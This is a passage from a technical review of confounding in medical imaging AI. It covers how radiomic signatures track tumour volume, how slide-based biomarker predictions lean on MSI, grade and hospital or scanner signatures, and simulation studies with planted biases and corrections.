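This also explains why the signature worked at other hospitals. The correlation with volume comes from the formulas, so it appears at every hospital, and larger tumours are associated with shorter survival in both types of cancer. External validation was a sound test of whether the signature predicts survival, but it was unlikely to reveal that the signature was a proxy for volume.

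### How stability tests favour volume

Choosing features for their stability probably made the problem worse, as Welch and colleagues point out. Stability tests usually use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which in its simplest form is

ICC = variance between patients / (variance between patients + variance between repeat measurements)

The logarithm of energy is the logarithm of N, the number of voxels, plus the logarithm of average squared brightness. Suppose the brightness part has a variance of 1 between patients and also 1 between repeat scans, so its ICC is only 0.5. Suppose also that the logarithm of N varies independently, with a variance of 16 between patients, and that repeat scans reproduce it perfectly. The ICC of energy is then 17/18, or 0.94, which passes a strict stability test even though the brightness part is unreliable.

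The share of features that pass also depends on the patients. *Assessing robustness of radiomic features by image perturbation* (2018) computed 4,032 features from repeat CT scans and counted a feature as robust if its ICC was at least 0.90. By this standard, 73.5% of features were robust in 31 patients with lung cancer and 34.0% in 19 patients with head and neck cancer. Because repeat scans are often unavailable, the study also tested altering a single scan by adding noise, shifting it and changing the tumour outline. Judged against the repeat scans, the best combination of alterations wrongly passed 3.3% of features in lung cancer and 10.0% in head and neck cancer. These checks are useful for judging whether a feature is repeatable, but tumour volume itself would do well on them because they don't test what a feature measures.

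*A multicenter study on radiomic features from T2-weighted images* (2020) combined a stability test with image scrambling. The researchers took MRI scans of a phantom, an artificial object built to resemble a pelvis, at several centres. A phantom has no disease and doesn't change between scans, so differences between its scans come from the equipment and the processing. The researchers judged a feature to be stable only because it followed shape if it had a rank correlation above 0.8 with a shape feature and its values in the original and scrambled images agreed. They recommended leaving such features out of any model.

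### How much of the original claim survives

Putz and Fietkau accept the main result but qualify it. Aerts and colleagues had compared their signature with volume. In their three test groups, volume alone had c-indices of 0.63, 0.68 and 0.65, and adding the signature raised these to 0.65, 0.69 and 0.68. The improvements were statistically significant but amounted to one to three more correctly ordered pairs in every hundred. Welch and colleagues also used different software from the original team, which would have changed the feature values, and their head and neck patients came from a different study.

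Compactness is the exception among the four features. Its rank correlation with volume was only −0.38, and it predicted survival independently of volume when Welch and colleagues put both in a Cox model. It is computed as V/√(πA³), where V is the tumour's volume and A its surface area, so it is highest for a sphere and does not change if a tumour grows but keeps its shape.

Benjamin Haibe-Kains, another co-author of the 2019 study, leads bhklab, a laboratory that still uses the signature as a test case. The *Usage Guide* for bhklab's software gives compactness a weight of −16.5. A tumour half as compact as a sphere would therefore have a hazard about 55% higher than a spherical one, if the other features were equal. The program computes compactness from the tumour's outline, so scrambling the voxels does not change it.

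The evidence is therefore strong that the signature predicts survival mainly through volume. The evidence that volume is the only contributor is weaker, since shape appears to add something and the original comparison found a small gain. But neither result supports the heterogeneity interpretation. An irregular outline may well indicate an aggressive tumour, but it is a different property from a varied interior.

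### What each kind of scrambling removes

Scrambling is a negative control, a test on data from which the claimed signal has been removed. The information it removes depends on which voxels change and how. Scott's software package *Radiomic Extraction and Analysis for DICOM Images* (READII) can change the tumour, everything except the tumour, or the whole image. It can shuffle the existing values, sample from them with replacement, or generate random values within the original range.

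The two four-by-four squares from the start of this report had contrasts of 16 and about 5.3. After their brightness values are shuffled, the expected contrast is about 8.5 for both, because the original arrangement no longer matters. Energy stays at 208 for both. Shuffling within the tumour therefore removes texture but keeps every feature that depends only on the outline or the set of brightness values.

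Drawing with replacement has nearly the same effect, except that the mix of values changes slightly by chance. Generating new values within the range changes the mix more. Two tumours with the same darkest and brightest voxels will then have a similar mix of values, even if one was mostly dark and the other mostly bright. The outline and the number of voxels stay the same, so energy would still rise with volume.

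The choice of region matters most for deep features. A radiomics program receives the tumour's outline as a separate file, but a foundation model often receives only a block of the image and can use anything visible in it.

| Region shuffled | Information left for a radiomic feature | Information left for a network that sees the image |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour | Shape, number of voxels, the tumour's brightness values | Size and shape of the scrambled patch, its brightness values, surrounding anatomy |
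| Everything except the tumour | All of it, apart from small effects of filtering at the edge | The whole tumour, including its size |
| Whole image | Shape, number of voxels, a random sample of the image's brightness values | Overall brightness of the image |

If a network predicts survival equally well after the tumour's voxels are shuffled, its accuracy doesn't depend on the tumour's texture. It could still depend on size, because the edge of the shuffled region is visible. If the network performs equally well after everything except the tumour is shuffled, its accuracy doesn't depend on the surrounding anatomy. A fall in performance is harder to interpret, because a shuffled scan is unlike anything in the network's training data and could distort its features for that reason alone.

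Cropping and resizing an image can remove some of the information about tumour size. READII-2-ROQC, the Haibe-Kains laboratory's pipeline for running these controls, can crop an image to a cube and resize it, for example to 50 voxels along each side. If the cube fits closely around the tumour, small and large tumours fill about the same share of it. Some information about size may still remain, because enlarging a small tumour adds interpolated voxels, which make it look smoother than a large one.

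bhklab's *Data Sources* lists the scans documented for the pipeline. They include the 422 lung cancer patients from the original signature, 137 head and neck patients, another 3,346 head and neck patients from a collection called RADCURE, and 17 scans of a phantom. A 2026 paper based on the pipeline, *Negative controls reveal volume-driven confounding in radiomics and imaging foundation model features*, covers 3,552 tumour volumes. As its title indicates, the confounding extends to deep features, so replacing fixed formulas with a trained network doesn't remove the need for these controls.

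### Evidence of a signal beyond volume

Some image models predict outcome from more than tumour volume. In *A Machine Learning Challenge for Prognostic Modelling in Head and Neck Cancer* (2021), teams built competing models for the same patients, and the organisers checked how strongly each model's predictions correlated with tumour volume. Predictions from radiomic features tended to correlate strongly with volume, with rank correlations above 0.5. Predictions from two of the three convolutional networks, which learn their features from the image, also correlated with volume, but less strongly.

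The best model that used only images made predictions that had a rank correlation of just 0.22 with tumour volume, and its AUROC of 0.77 was higher than that of volume alone. Volume therefore cannot fully explain its predictions. Two other models used volume and medical records as inputs, and their predictions also had correlations with volume below 0.5. The published version, *Multi-institutional Prognostic Modeling in Head and Neck Cancer*, reports that the top models had a low but nonzero correlation with volume, and that performance across the entries fell as predictions depended more on volume.

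This is good evidence that head and neck scans contain prognostic information other than tumour volume, but it doesn't show what that information is. A neck scan also shows lymph nodes, muscle and the airway, any of which might indicate how ill a patient is. A low correlation with volume rules out only volume as a proxy, so researchers would have to test separately whether the features measure heterogeneity.

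*Non-invasive Liver Fibrosis Screening on CT Images using Radiomics* (2022) used a similar check on models trained to detect liver scarring from a region drawn on the scan. To test whether the models relied on the size of that region, the researchers trained another model on its volume alone. They also trained models on pixel spacing, the distance between neighbouring pixels, because it can differ with the scan settings. They found that volume carried some information, but the radiomic features contained a significant additional signal.

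Controlling for volume is easier when studying liver fibrosis than when studying cancer survival. Tumour size is part of the disease, so it is bound to be related to outcome, whereas the size of a region drawn on the liver depends largely on who draws it. But the fibrosis result gives less support to claims about tumours, because scarring affects the tissue itself and the task was to detect it, not to predict survival.

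Researchers have struggled to find radiomic models that predict lung cancer survival better than tumour volume does. *Structured Proxy Features for Multimodal NSCLC Survival Prediction from Pretreatment CT* (2026) reviews models that other researchers built with the 422-patient dataset, which became public in 2014. The c-indices it discusses range from 0.577 to 0.608. Welch and colleagues obtained 0.60 in lung cancer from scrambled scans. The comparison is rough because studies divide the patients differently, but a c-index of 0.60 on these data is not enough to show that a new model uses anything beyond the tumour's size and shape.

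The lowest of those values, 0.577, came from a model restricted to features that stay stable when the outline changes. The review argues that this filter discarded features with prognostic information. If so, stability filters can fail by keeping features that merely follow volume and by removing features that are sensitive to the outline but measure something other than volume.

### The surrounding organ and the scanner

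Even if a feature does not simply measure tumour volume, it may reflect where in the body the tumour grows. In *Tumor morphology on CT radiomics*, Rostami, Guérendel and colleagues found that the local anatomical environment, rather than the type of the original cancer, largely determines how tumours appear in CT features. If so, a bowel cancer that has spread to the liver would tend to resemble other liver tumours more than the bowel tumour it came from.

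This has several plausible explanations. Voxels at the edge of a tumour contain a mixture of tumour and surrounding tissue, so air darkens the edge of a lung tumour but not that of a liver tumour. Organs also differ in blood supply, which affects how much of the injected contrast agent reaches the tumour. Whatever the reason, a feature could predict survival in a mixed group of patients by indicating where the cancer has spread, because patients with liver metastases may have a different outlook from those with lung metastases. Comparing tumours within the same organ would remove this explanation.

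Scanner settings are another possible source of a feature's predictive power. Slice thickness and image sharpness affect texture and vary between hospitals. If a hospital with sicker patients also uses thicker slices, a feature that responds to slice thickness will predict survival. *Detection of Confounders and Potential Confounders in Computed Tomography Lung Datasets* warns that differences too small for a radiologist to notice can seriously reduce a model's accuracy. It proposes searching the technical information stored with each scan for possible confounders, though this can only find settings that the scanner recorded.

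Several of these problems appeared in *How Robust Are Prognostic Radiomic Features?* (2026), which pooled patients from different cohorts with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, and compared three techniques for selecting MRI features that predict survival. All three selected age, a known predictor of survival, so they could find a genuine predictor. They also consistently selected the maximum brightness in one type of MRI image. That value is taken from the whole image, so it may lie outside the tumour, and MRI brightness has no fixed unit. The study suggests that the value may be a proxy for the cohort, the scanner, the scanning protocol or some characteristic of the patient.

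Feature names also caused confusion. The software reported some whole-image statistics twice, once for the part of the tumour that takes up contrast agent and once for its dead core. Both values came from the same image and had identical hazard ratios, although their names suggested different measurements. Another selected feature, the voxel count, was the volume of the region.

The texture results from this study also directly test whether texture features measure heterogeneity. If they do, and more heterogeneous tumours are more dangerous, features that rise with patchiness should all be associated with shorter survival. Zone entropy, which is high when an image has patches of many sizes and grey levels, was associated with shorter survival, but features that respond to small patches or to a wide spread of grey levels were not. Uniformly dark areas of dead tissue were associated with longer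 survival, even though a larger volume of dead tissue was associated with shorter survival. The study concludes that these associations do not fit a simple reading of texture as heterogeneity, and that which features researchers identify as prognostic depends strongly on how they filter and rank them.

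## Do models that read tissue slides detect the biomarker or its correlates?

A tissue slide shows individual cells, which a scan cannot, so features computed from slides are more likely to measure biology directly. Many researchers have trained networks to predict biomarkers from H&E slides. These biomarkers are usually molecular properties, such as a mutation or the presence of a hormone receptor, that a laboratory would otherwise measure with a separate test. The researchers claim that these properties visibly affect the tissue and that the network detects the effect.

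The best example is microsatellite instability (MSI), a fault in DNA repair that lets errors build up in short repeated stretches of DNA. Bowel cancers with MSI often grow in solid sheets, produce mucus and contain many lymphocytes, all of which a pathologist can see. In *Assessing genotype−phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning* (2025), Gustav, van Treeck and colleagues trained a network on 731 patients with bowel cancer and tested it on 645 patients from two other cohorts. Its AUROC for MSI was 0.93.

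Other researchers have looked for such traces more widely. *A systematic pan-cancer study on deep learning-based prediction of multi-omic biomarkers* covers mutations in genes that drive cancer, the activity of genes and proteins, biomarkers already in clinical use, and survival. *Screen Them All* (2024) describes a network trained to reproduce the results of a 505-gene test. For the 80 biomarkers it predicted best, the mean AUROC was 0.89 across 15 common cancers. A 2026 review of 110 studies, *Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers*, concludes that routine slides contain hidden molecular information.

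In any of these studies, though, the network could be using a proxy for the biomarker. An early study of hormone receptors, *Determining breast cancer biomarker status and associated morphological features using deep learning*, found that its models had mostly learned associations pathologists already knew. The models also tended to classify patches from mucus-producing breast tumours as receptor-negative, although most such tumours are receptor-positive. The researchers suggested that this happened because the training data contained too few of these tumours.

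### How much of a BRAF prediction could come from MSI

In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this problem, on 8,221 patients with breast, bowel, lung or endometrial cancer. They first measured how strongly the biomarkers depend on one another. For each pair of biomarkers in each cohort, they calculated an odds ratio and applied Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a split this uneven if the two were unrelated, and they corrected for the large number of tests.

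Mutations in BRAF, a gene that controls cell growth, often occur together with MSI. Dawood and colleagues use this pair as their main example, and the test patients of Gustav and colleagues make it possible to work through the numbers:

| | BRAF mutated | BRAF not mutated |
|---|---|---|
| MSI | 96 | 81 |
| No MSI | 39 | 429 |

The odds of a BRAF mutation are 96/81 with MSI and 39/429 without it, so the odds ratio is about 13.

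Now imagine a test that detects MSI perfectly and contains no other information about BRAF. It would be positive in 71% of patients with a BRAF mutation (96 of 135) and negative in 84% of those without one (429 of 510). The AUROC of a yes-or-no test is the average of these two shares, which is 0.78. The network's actual AUROC for BRAF was also 0.78. The same calculation for two other genes gives similar agreement, with the absence of MSI serving as the predictor for KRAS:

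| Mutated gene | Network's AUROC | AUROC of a perfect MSI test |
|---|---|---|
| BRAF | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| RNF43 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| KRAS | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The network also seems to detect some sign of the BRAF mutation besides MSI. Its AUROC for MSI was 0.93, and a BRAF score that contained only this imperfect MSI signal would have an AUROC of about 0.74, lower than the one Gustav and colleagues observed. Among patients without MSI, they found AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.70 for BRAF, which indicate weak but real discrimination. If the network had an AUROC of 0.65 for BRAF among patients with the same MSI status, its overall AUROC would be about 0.79, close to the observed value.

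This reliance on MSI affects predictions for individual slides. One tumour had MSI and produced mucus but had no BRAF mutation, and the network scored it 0.99 for MSI and 0.95 for BRAF mutation. Removing MSI from the training labels barely changed the AUROC for BRAF, which went from 0.77 to 0.76 in one test cohort and from 0.83 to 0.82 in the other. A network can evidently learn what MSI looks like from the labels of mutations that accompany it.

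### Accuracy among similar patients

Dawood and colleagues tested for this kind of reliance by recalculating accuracy within strata, which are groups of patients who share the same value of a second property. For a BRAF model, one stratum might contain only tumours with MSI. They chose second properties that were significantly associated with the biomarker, including other biomarkers, the total number of mutations and tumour grade, which is a pathologist's rating of how abnormal a tumour looks under the microscope.

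The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026) compares models with an "ideal" model that responds only to the biomarker's own effects on the tissue. If those effects are the same at every grade, the ideal model should perform about equally well in each grade. A model that relies on grade will do worse when all the tumours have the same grade. Dawood and colleagues also used permutation tests, which repeatedly shuffle labels at random to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce.

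Grouping patients by BRAF status substantially reduced AUROCs for MSI, and grouping them by MSI status reduced those for BRAF. Accuracy for the oestrogen receptor (ER), which helps determine whether hormone treatment will work in breast cancer, fell among tumours with a CDH1 gene mutation. Grouping by grade had similar effects. In the table, TCGA is The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection of slides and molecular data, and CPTAC is a separate collection used for external testing.

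| Biomarker | Patients | AUROC, all grades | AUROC, restricted by grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP53 mutation | Endometrial cancer, TCGA | 0.83 | 0.77 (high grade) |
| TP53 mutation | Endometrial cancer, CPTAC | 0.61 | 0.53 (high grade) |
| TP53 mutation | Breast cancer, TCGA | 0.84 | about 0.73 (within each grade) |
| ER | White patients with breast cancer, TCGA | 0.85 | 0.66 (grade 1) |

Grade alone, which pathologists already assess, was also nearly as accurate as the networks on certain tasks. *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, a University of Warwick press release about the study, gives accuracy scores on those tasks of just over 80% for the networks and about 75% for grade alone.

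The results from CPTAC are harder to interpret. Another TP53 model had an AUROC of 0.70 for high-grade endometrial tumours in TCGA but 0.36 in CPTAC, so it ranked patients worse than chance. Dawood and colleagues attribute this to a difference in how grade and mutation are related: high-grade tumours were more likely than others to have TP53 mutations in TCGA, but less likely in CPTAC. This could explain a lower AUROC among all patients, but it doesn't fully explain a reversal among high-grade tumours alone. Some other property associated with TP53 may also have changed, or there may have been too few tumours for a reliable estimate.

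### Objections from the reviewers

In the published peer review, one reviewer asked whether the problem was specific to the models tested, since other researchers had reported good results from models that predict many properties at once. The original manuscript tested two kinds of model, one that pools patches by attention and one that connects them in a graph. Dawood and colleagues added TITAN, a foundation model trained on 330,000 slides paired with pathology reports, and used its features to predict biomarkers one at a time and all together.

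For TP53 in endometrial cancer, the model that predicted all the biomarkers together had AUROCs of 0.86 for all TCGA patients and 0.77 for those with high-grade tumours. In CPTAC, the external cohort, these fell to 0.74 and 0.60. Joint prediction performed better on the external patients but still lost accuracy when grade was held constant.

Another reviewer suspected that differences between patient populations explained the results. In reply, Dawood and colleagues compared breast cancer patients with and without each biomarker. The groups were similar in age and sex and differed at most moderately in race, but they differed more in grade. Accuracy still dropped when they analyzed only the 717 White patients, the source of the ER figures in the table. Demographic differences are therefore an unlikely explanation, at least in breast cancer.

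The same reviewer asked whether the models had too few training examples of each combination of mutations. Dawood and colleagues answered that every type of model showed the problem, and that more data alone would not solve it because the data would have to cover nearly every combination. The first point is weak because all the models learned from much the same patients, so a shortage of examples would affect every one of them. A shortage could also explain part of the drop for TP53 in breast cancer, where the researchers trained a separate model for each grade and so had fewer patients for each model. It is less likely to explain the endometrial results, which compare one model's accuracy in all patients with its accuracy in high-grade tumours.

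A third reviewer, otherwise enthusiastic, asked why the study used AUROC as its measure. AUROC can stay the same even when all the scores at a new hospital shift upwards. Dawood and colleagues agreed that AUROC does not show whether a model is ready for use, and said they used it only to detect confounding.

### Hospital signatures in slides

Even a biomarker that is independent of all others can be confounded with the hospital that supplied the slide. Hospitals differ in how they preserve, cut, stain and scan tissue, and in which patients they treat. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, studied more than 3,000 TCGA patients with six types of cancer. They trained networks to identify the hospital from the slide and obtained average AUROCs between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the cancer. Common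 methods of standardising the colours reduced these values, but the average stayed above 0.85.

To test whether staining could produce hospital signatures, Howard and colleagues ran a simulation with 69 breast cancer patients from one hospital. They picked 23 slides for a network to recognise, and varied how many showed ER-negative tumours and how many had an artificial staining fault. When all 23 had the fault, the network recognised them perfectly, and converting the images to greyscale lowered the AUROC only to 0.934. Real differences between patients also contribute to hospital signatures, but a network given only patients' clinical characteristics identified the hospital with an average AUROC of just 0.623.

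A hospital signature becomes a problem when the biomarker is more common at some hospitals than at others. Suppose hospital A stains its slides dark and 80% of its patients have a mutation, while hospital B stains its slides pale and 20% of its patients have it. If both send the same number of slides, a model that detects only the darkness of the stain has an AUROC of 0.80. Ordinary cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on some patients and tests it on the rest, would not expose the model's reliance on the stain, because both hospitals appear in the training and test data. If the test data contain only hospital A's slides, all of them are dark, so the AUROC is 0.50.

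Howard and colleagues therefore proposed preserved-site cross-validation, which keeps all the patients from a hospital in the same part of the data, so that no model is tested on a hospital it was trained on. Dividing hospitals at random could leave one part with hardly any positive cases, so they used an optimisation method to make the share of positive cases as equal as possible across the parts. The method balanced the parts perfectly for 32 of the 58 properties they examined, but left substantial imbalances for seven, all in bowel cancer.

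Of the 56 properties that were predictable under ordinary cross-validation, 51 had a lower AUROC when hospitals were kept together, and 20 were no longer detectable. The average fall across all 58 was 0.069, but it varied widely:

| Property | Cancer | Ordinary AUROC | Preserved-site AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry | Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Survival without progression at 3 years | Lung, squamous cell | 0.589 | 0.485 |
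| RHOA mutation | Head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| RNF43 mutation | Bowel | 0.688 | 0.494 |

The accuracy of predictions of ER, of MSI and BRAF in bowel cancer, and of TP53 in several cancers declined little or not at all. Prediction accuracy for these same biomarkers fell in the analysis by Dawood and colleagues. Preserved-site cross-validation can show that a prediction does not depend on recognising particular hospitals, but MSI accompanies BRAF mutations at most hospitals, so a BRAF model that relies on MSI will still pass this test.

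A failure in this test is also inconclusive. Accuracy can fall because the model relied on features specific to the hospital, or because unfamiliar staining makes a real trace of the mutation harder to detect. Some of the mutations were also rare, which makes their AUROCs unreliable. RNF43 mutations were undetectable in the preserved-site test, yet the network that Gustav and colleagues trained on other cohorts predicted them in TCGA with an AUROC of 0.80. The calculation above suggests that much of that accuracy could have come from MSI.

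### Hospitals and scanners in foundation models

Foundation models learn from far more slides than the networks of 2021, so one might expect their features to depend less on the hospital. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of them on 2,000 patches from five cancers and five sources of tissue. For each patch they found the 50 others with the most similar features, and calculated

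robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same hospital

with both counts added up over all patches. If an average patch has 30 neighbours of the same cancer type and 40 from the same hospital, the index is 0.75. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, with 1.2. UNI2-h scored 0.93 and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74.

A simple classifier trained on the features of Phikon-v2 identified the hospital with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83% accuracy. For UNI2-h, the figures were 96% and 75%. The hospital also influenced which mistakes the models made. When a nearest-neighbour classifier assigned a patch to the wrong cancer type, de Jong and colleagues checked which hospitals the misleading neighbours came from. By chance, one in five would have come from the same hospital as the patch. In Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did.

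*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to a benchmark called PathoROB, which tested 20 foundation models on slides from 34 hospitals. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the models' robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and no model was fully robust. Models trained on more data tended to score higher (correlation 0.692). But standardising the stains and correcting the features for hospital differences did not eliminate the loss of accuracy between hospitals, even when combined.

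These comparisons cannot fully separate technical differences from differences between patients. Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* by scanning the same 384 breast cancer slides on five scanners, so any difference between the five images of a slide must come from the scanning. Most of the 14 networks they tested had features that differed markedly between scanners.

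However, AUROCs for grade and for routine biomarkers such as ER remained largely similar across scanners, while calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, changed. For example, a model might give the same slide a probability of 45% on one scanner and 55% on another. If every slide shifts by about the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but a doctor who treats patients above 50% would make different decisions. A feature can therefore contain a strong scanner signature that doesn't account for a model's AUROC. To show that it does, researchers also need evidence about the predictions, such as the same-hospital errors found by de Jong and colleagues.

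Some newer results are more encouraging. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* (2026), a study of soft-tissue tumours, found that several foundation models performed well despite changes in stain and scanner, particularly if the training data included a few slides with varied staining. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) raised the average PathoROB score of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87 through further training, which also improved their performance on other tasks. But averages can hide failures on particular images. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) found that every patch-level model had some samples for which technical similarity outweighed biological similarity.

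### When the correlated sign is itself biology

In interpreting their BRAF result, Gustav and colleagues describe the appearance associated with MSI as "an integrated phenotype rather than a confounder", meaning that several related molecular changes produce the same visible effects. On this view, a network that detects those effects is detecting real biology.

This is a good reply to some of the results on grade. Suppose that TP53 mutations make cells more abnormal and so raise a tumour's grade. Grade then reflects the mutation's visible effects, and comparing only tumours of the same grade removes some of the evidence that a good model should use. The fall in AUROC from 0.83 to 0.77 in endometrial cancer would not count against the model. A strong result from grade alone would also show that the mutation has visible effects, although pathologists would already be recording them. The AUROCs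 would look the same if something else caused both the mutation and the high grade, so testing this explanation requires evidence about what the mutation does to the tissue.

The reply is less successful for BRAF, because the biological property the network detects is mostly MSI. Of the 645 test patients, 81 had MSI without a BRAF mutation and 39 had a BRAF mutation without MSI, so predicting BRAF status from MSI would be wrong for almost one patient in five. Dawood and colleagues point out that the difference matters for treatment, because MSI predicts response to immunotherapy, whereas BRAF mutations call for drugs that block the mutated protein. The feature could be a valid measure of MSI-related appearance and still be a poor measure of BRAF status.

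If a mutation always produced the same visible effects, a model that detected them should keep most of its accuracy at a new hospital, provided the slides were of similar quality. Shared biology therefore doesn't explain a large fall in accuracy in another cohort. Such a fall suggests that the model relied on an association specific to the original patients, or that technical differences hid the effects.

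The reply is weakest for hospital signatures, since a mutation does not change the colour of a stain. A signature can still include some biology, because hospitals treat different patients. Howard and colleagues checked whether models predicting ancestry relied on the hospital signature at the University of Chicago, the only hospital in the breast cancer data where most patients had African ancestry. Models trained with ordinary cross-validation wrongly assigned African ancestry to patches from patients with European ancestry there more often than models that had never seen the hospital's slides. The estimate is rough because only three of the 20 patients had European ancestry, but the error is in the direction expected if the models had learned to recognise the hospital.

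## What do tests with known true factors show?

Researchers rarely know all the factors that affect how a patient's tumour looks in an image, so a feature that seems to follow one factor may follow another that nobody recorded. In a simulation, the experimenter sets the factors and can check which of them a model recovered.

*Review of Disentanglement Approaches for Medical Applications* (Fragemann, Ardizzone and colleagues, 2022) describes several ways to score how well features recover the true factors, and notes that researchers have not agreed on a single definition of success. In one common set of three scores, informativeness is how much the features together reveal about the factors. Disentanglement is high if each feature responds to only one factor, and completeness is high if each factor affects only one feature.

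The earlier network, whose features were the sum and difference of dead tissue and immune cell density, would get a perfect score for informativeness, because the two features together determine both factors. It would score badly on disentanglement and completeness, because each feature responds to both factors. Another score, the mutual information gap, measures how much more information the most informative feature contains about a factor than the second most informative. The gap for dead tissue is zero here, because both features are equally informative about it.

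Some researchers consider completeness less important than the other two. For example, a network might represent an object's rotation with two features, a sine and a cosine. This lowers completeness even though neither feature mixes rotation with anything else.

These scores require the true value of every factor for every image. Those values are easy to get for computer-drawn shapes, but the shapes have little in common with a scan. The medical simulations below use more realistic data, and most of them score the consequences of recovering the true factors, such as whether a model estimates a treatment effect correctly.

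### Real lung scans with simulated survival

Van Amsterdam, Verhoeff and colleagues (2019), in *Eliminating biasing signals in lung cancer images for prognosis predictions*, combined real CT images with simulated patients. They took scans of 2,609 lung nodules, small growths that might be cancer, and measured each nodule's size and heterogeneity in every slice. They defined heterogeneity as the variance of brightness inside the nodule's outline. They then simulated 3,000 patients for training and 1,000 for testing, and gave each patient the real image whose nodule was closest to the patient's simulated size and heterogeneity.

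Apart from a little random noise, the simulation used these equations:

size = aggressiveness − fitness

survival = treatment − heterogeneity − 2 × aggressiveness − 0.5

Treatment is 1 for an intensive treatment and 0 for a milder one, so the true treatment effect is 1, in arbitrary units. Fitter patients are more likely to get the intensive treatment. The model does not receive tumour aggressiveness or patient fitness. Tumour size has no effect of its own on survival. It is a proxy for aggressiveness and predicts survival only because aggressive tumours grow larger.

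Size is also a collider, meaning a variable with two or more causes. Aggressiveness and fitness are unrelated among all patients, but if two patients have tumours of the same size, the fitter one must have the more aggressive tumour. For example, two patients with a size value of 0 could have fitness and aggressiveness both equal to 0.5 in one and −0.5 in the other. The fitter patient has about a 50% chance of intensive treatment, compared with 27% for the other, but would live 2 units less if both had the same treatment. Comparing patients with tumours of equal size therefore makes intensive treatment look less effective than it is, and a network that reads size from the image makes this comparison automatically.

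To prevent this, van Amsterdam and colleagues reserved one of the six features in the network's last layer for size. Training minimised the sum of three errors:

- the error in predicting survival;
- the difference between the reserved feature and the measured size;
- a penalty if a linear combination of the other five features could predict size better than simply guessing the average.

After training, they discarded the reserved feature and fitted an ordinary regression of survival on treatment and the other five.

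| Information used besides treatment | Prediction error | Estimated treatment effect (truth: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.74 | 1.02 |
| Whole image, ordinary network | 1.83 | 0.66 |
| Image, with the size feature discarded | 2.23 | 1.02 |
| Heterogeneity alone, in a regression | 1.99 | 1.00 |

The ordinary network predicted survival best but underestimated the treatment effect by a third, so anyone choosing a model by accuracy would have picked the wrong one for treatment decisions. The corrected network estimated the effect correctly, and the image still improved its predictions. Compared with using no image, it reduced the error about two-thirds as much as using heterogeneity alone did, which suggests that the five remaining features captured much, but not all, of the heterogeneity.

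The amount of bias depends on the equations. *Controlling for Biasing Signals in Images for Prognostic Models* (van Amsterdam and Eijkemans, 2019), an earlier version of the study, made treatment depend more strongly on fitness. The ordinary network's estimate was 0.41, and the corrected estimate was 0.99. Neither version shows how large the bias would be in real lung cancer.

The correction was also tested under easier conditions than it would face with patients. The researchers knew which factor to remove and could measure it. The method still worked when they recorded volume but the true factor was diameter, or the reverse, but this tests an error of scale, not a wrong causal diagram. Size and heterogeneity were also independent in the simulation. In real tumours they tend to be correlated, so forcing features to be unrelated to size could also remove some information about heterogeneity.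 The penalty covers only linear relationships, so it could miss a feature that was high for both very small and very large tumours.

If treatment and tumour size share a cause such as fitness, a more accurate survival model can give a worse estimate of the treatment's effect. This applies beyond the simulation because it follows from the causal diagram rather than the particular numbers. The simulation is weaker evidence about whether networks find heterogeneity in patients, because it defined heterogeneity as a property of the image.

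### Synthetic brains with a planted bias

The lung simulation provided a measurement of the misleading factor. A group at the University of Calgary studied what classifiers do when they are given no information about such a factor. Their tool, SimBA (Simulated Bias in Artificial Medical Images), creates new brains by deforming a standard brain MRI, using patterns of variation found in 50 real scans. Deforming the whole brain creates a distinct individual, and smaller local deformations represent a disease or a bias.

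In *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2023) simulated 2,002 brain images, half of them with a "disease" that deformed the left insular cortex. They added a second deformation, the bias effect, to 70% of the diseased brains and 30% of the healthy ones. A classifier that used only the bias effect would be right 70% of the time.

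Three versions of the dataset had the same simulated people and disease effects. One had a bias effect next to the diseased region, one had it in the opposite half of the brain, and one had no bias effect. The same network trained on each version from the same starting values, so any difference in the results had to come from the bias effect.

| | No bias effect | Nearby | Far away |
|---|---|---|---|
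| Overall accuracy | 84.8% | 87.7% | 86.8% |
| Diseased brains detected, bias group | 85.4% | 93.9% | 89.6% |
| Diseased brains detected, other group | 86.5% | 73.5% | 73.2% |
| Healthy brains called diseased, bias group | 15.3% | 26.8% | 19.4% |
| Healthy brains called diseased, other group | 16.4% | 7.8% | 8.6% |

The two groups in the first column contain the same people as in the other columns, but nobody has the bias effect. Adding the effect made the network more accurate overall, but it missed many more of the diseased brains that lacked the effect and wrongly flagged more of the healthy brains that had it. The rates in the table imply that if 30% of diseased brains and 70% of healthy ones at another hospital had the nearby effect, accuracy there would fall to about 79%, well below that of the network trained without the bias.

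Stanley and colleagues then tried three remedies. One of them, reweighing, gives more weight during training to rarer combinations, such as diseased brains without the bias effect, so that the effect no longer helps predict disease. Reweighing almost eliminated the differences between groups and, with the nearby effect, brought accuracy back to about 84%.

Unlearning instead changes the features until a classifier can't tell from them whether a brain has the bias effect. It reduced that classifier to chance, but with the nearby effect the groups still differed by 12 percentage points in detection and 16 in false alarms, after subtracting the small differences in the version without bias. Stanley and colleagues suggest that the bias and disease features may have been too similar to separate fully. A different classifier might also still have found the bias effect. Either way, a classifier's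 failure to detect a property in a network's features is weak evidence that the network has stopped using it.

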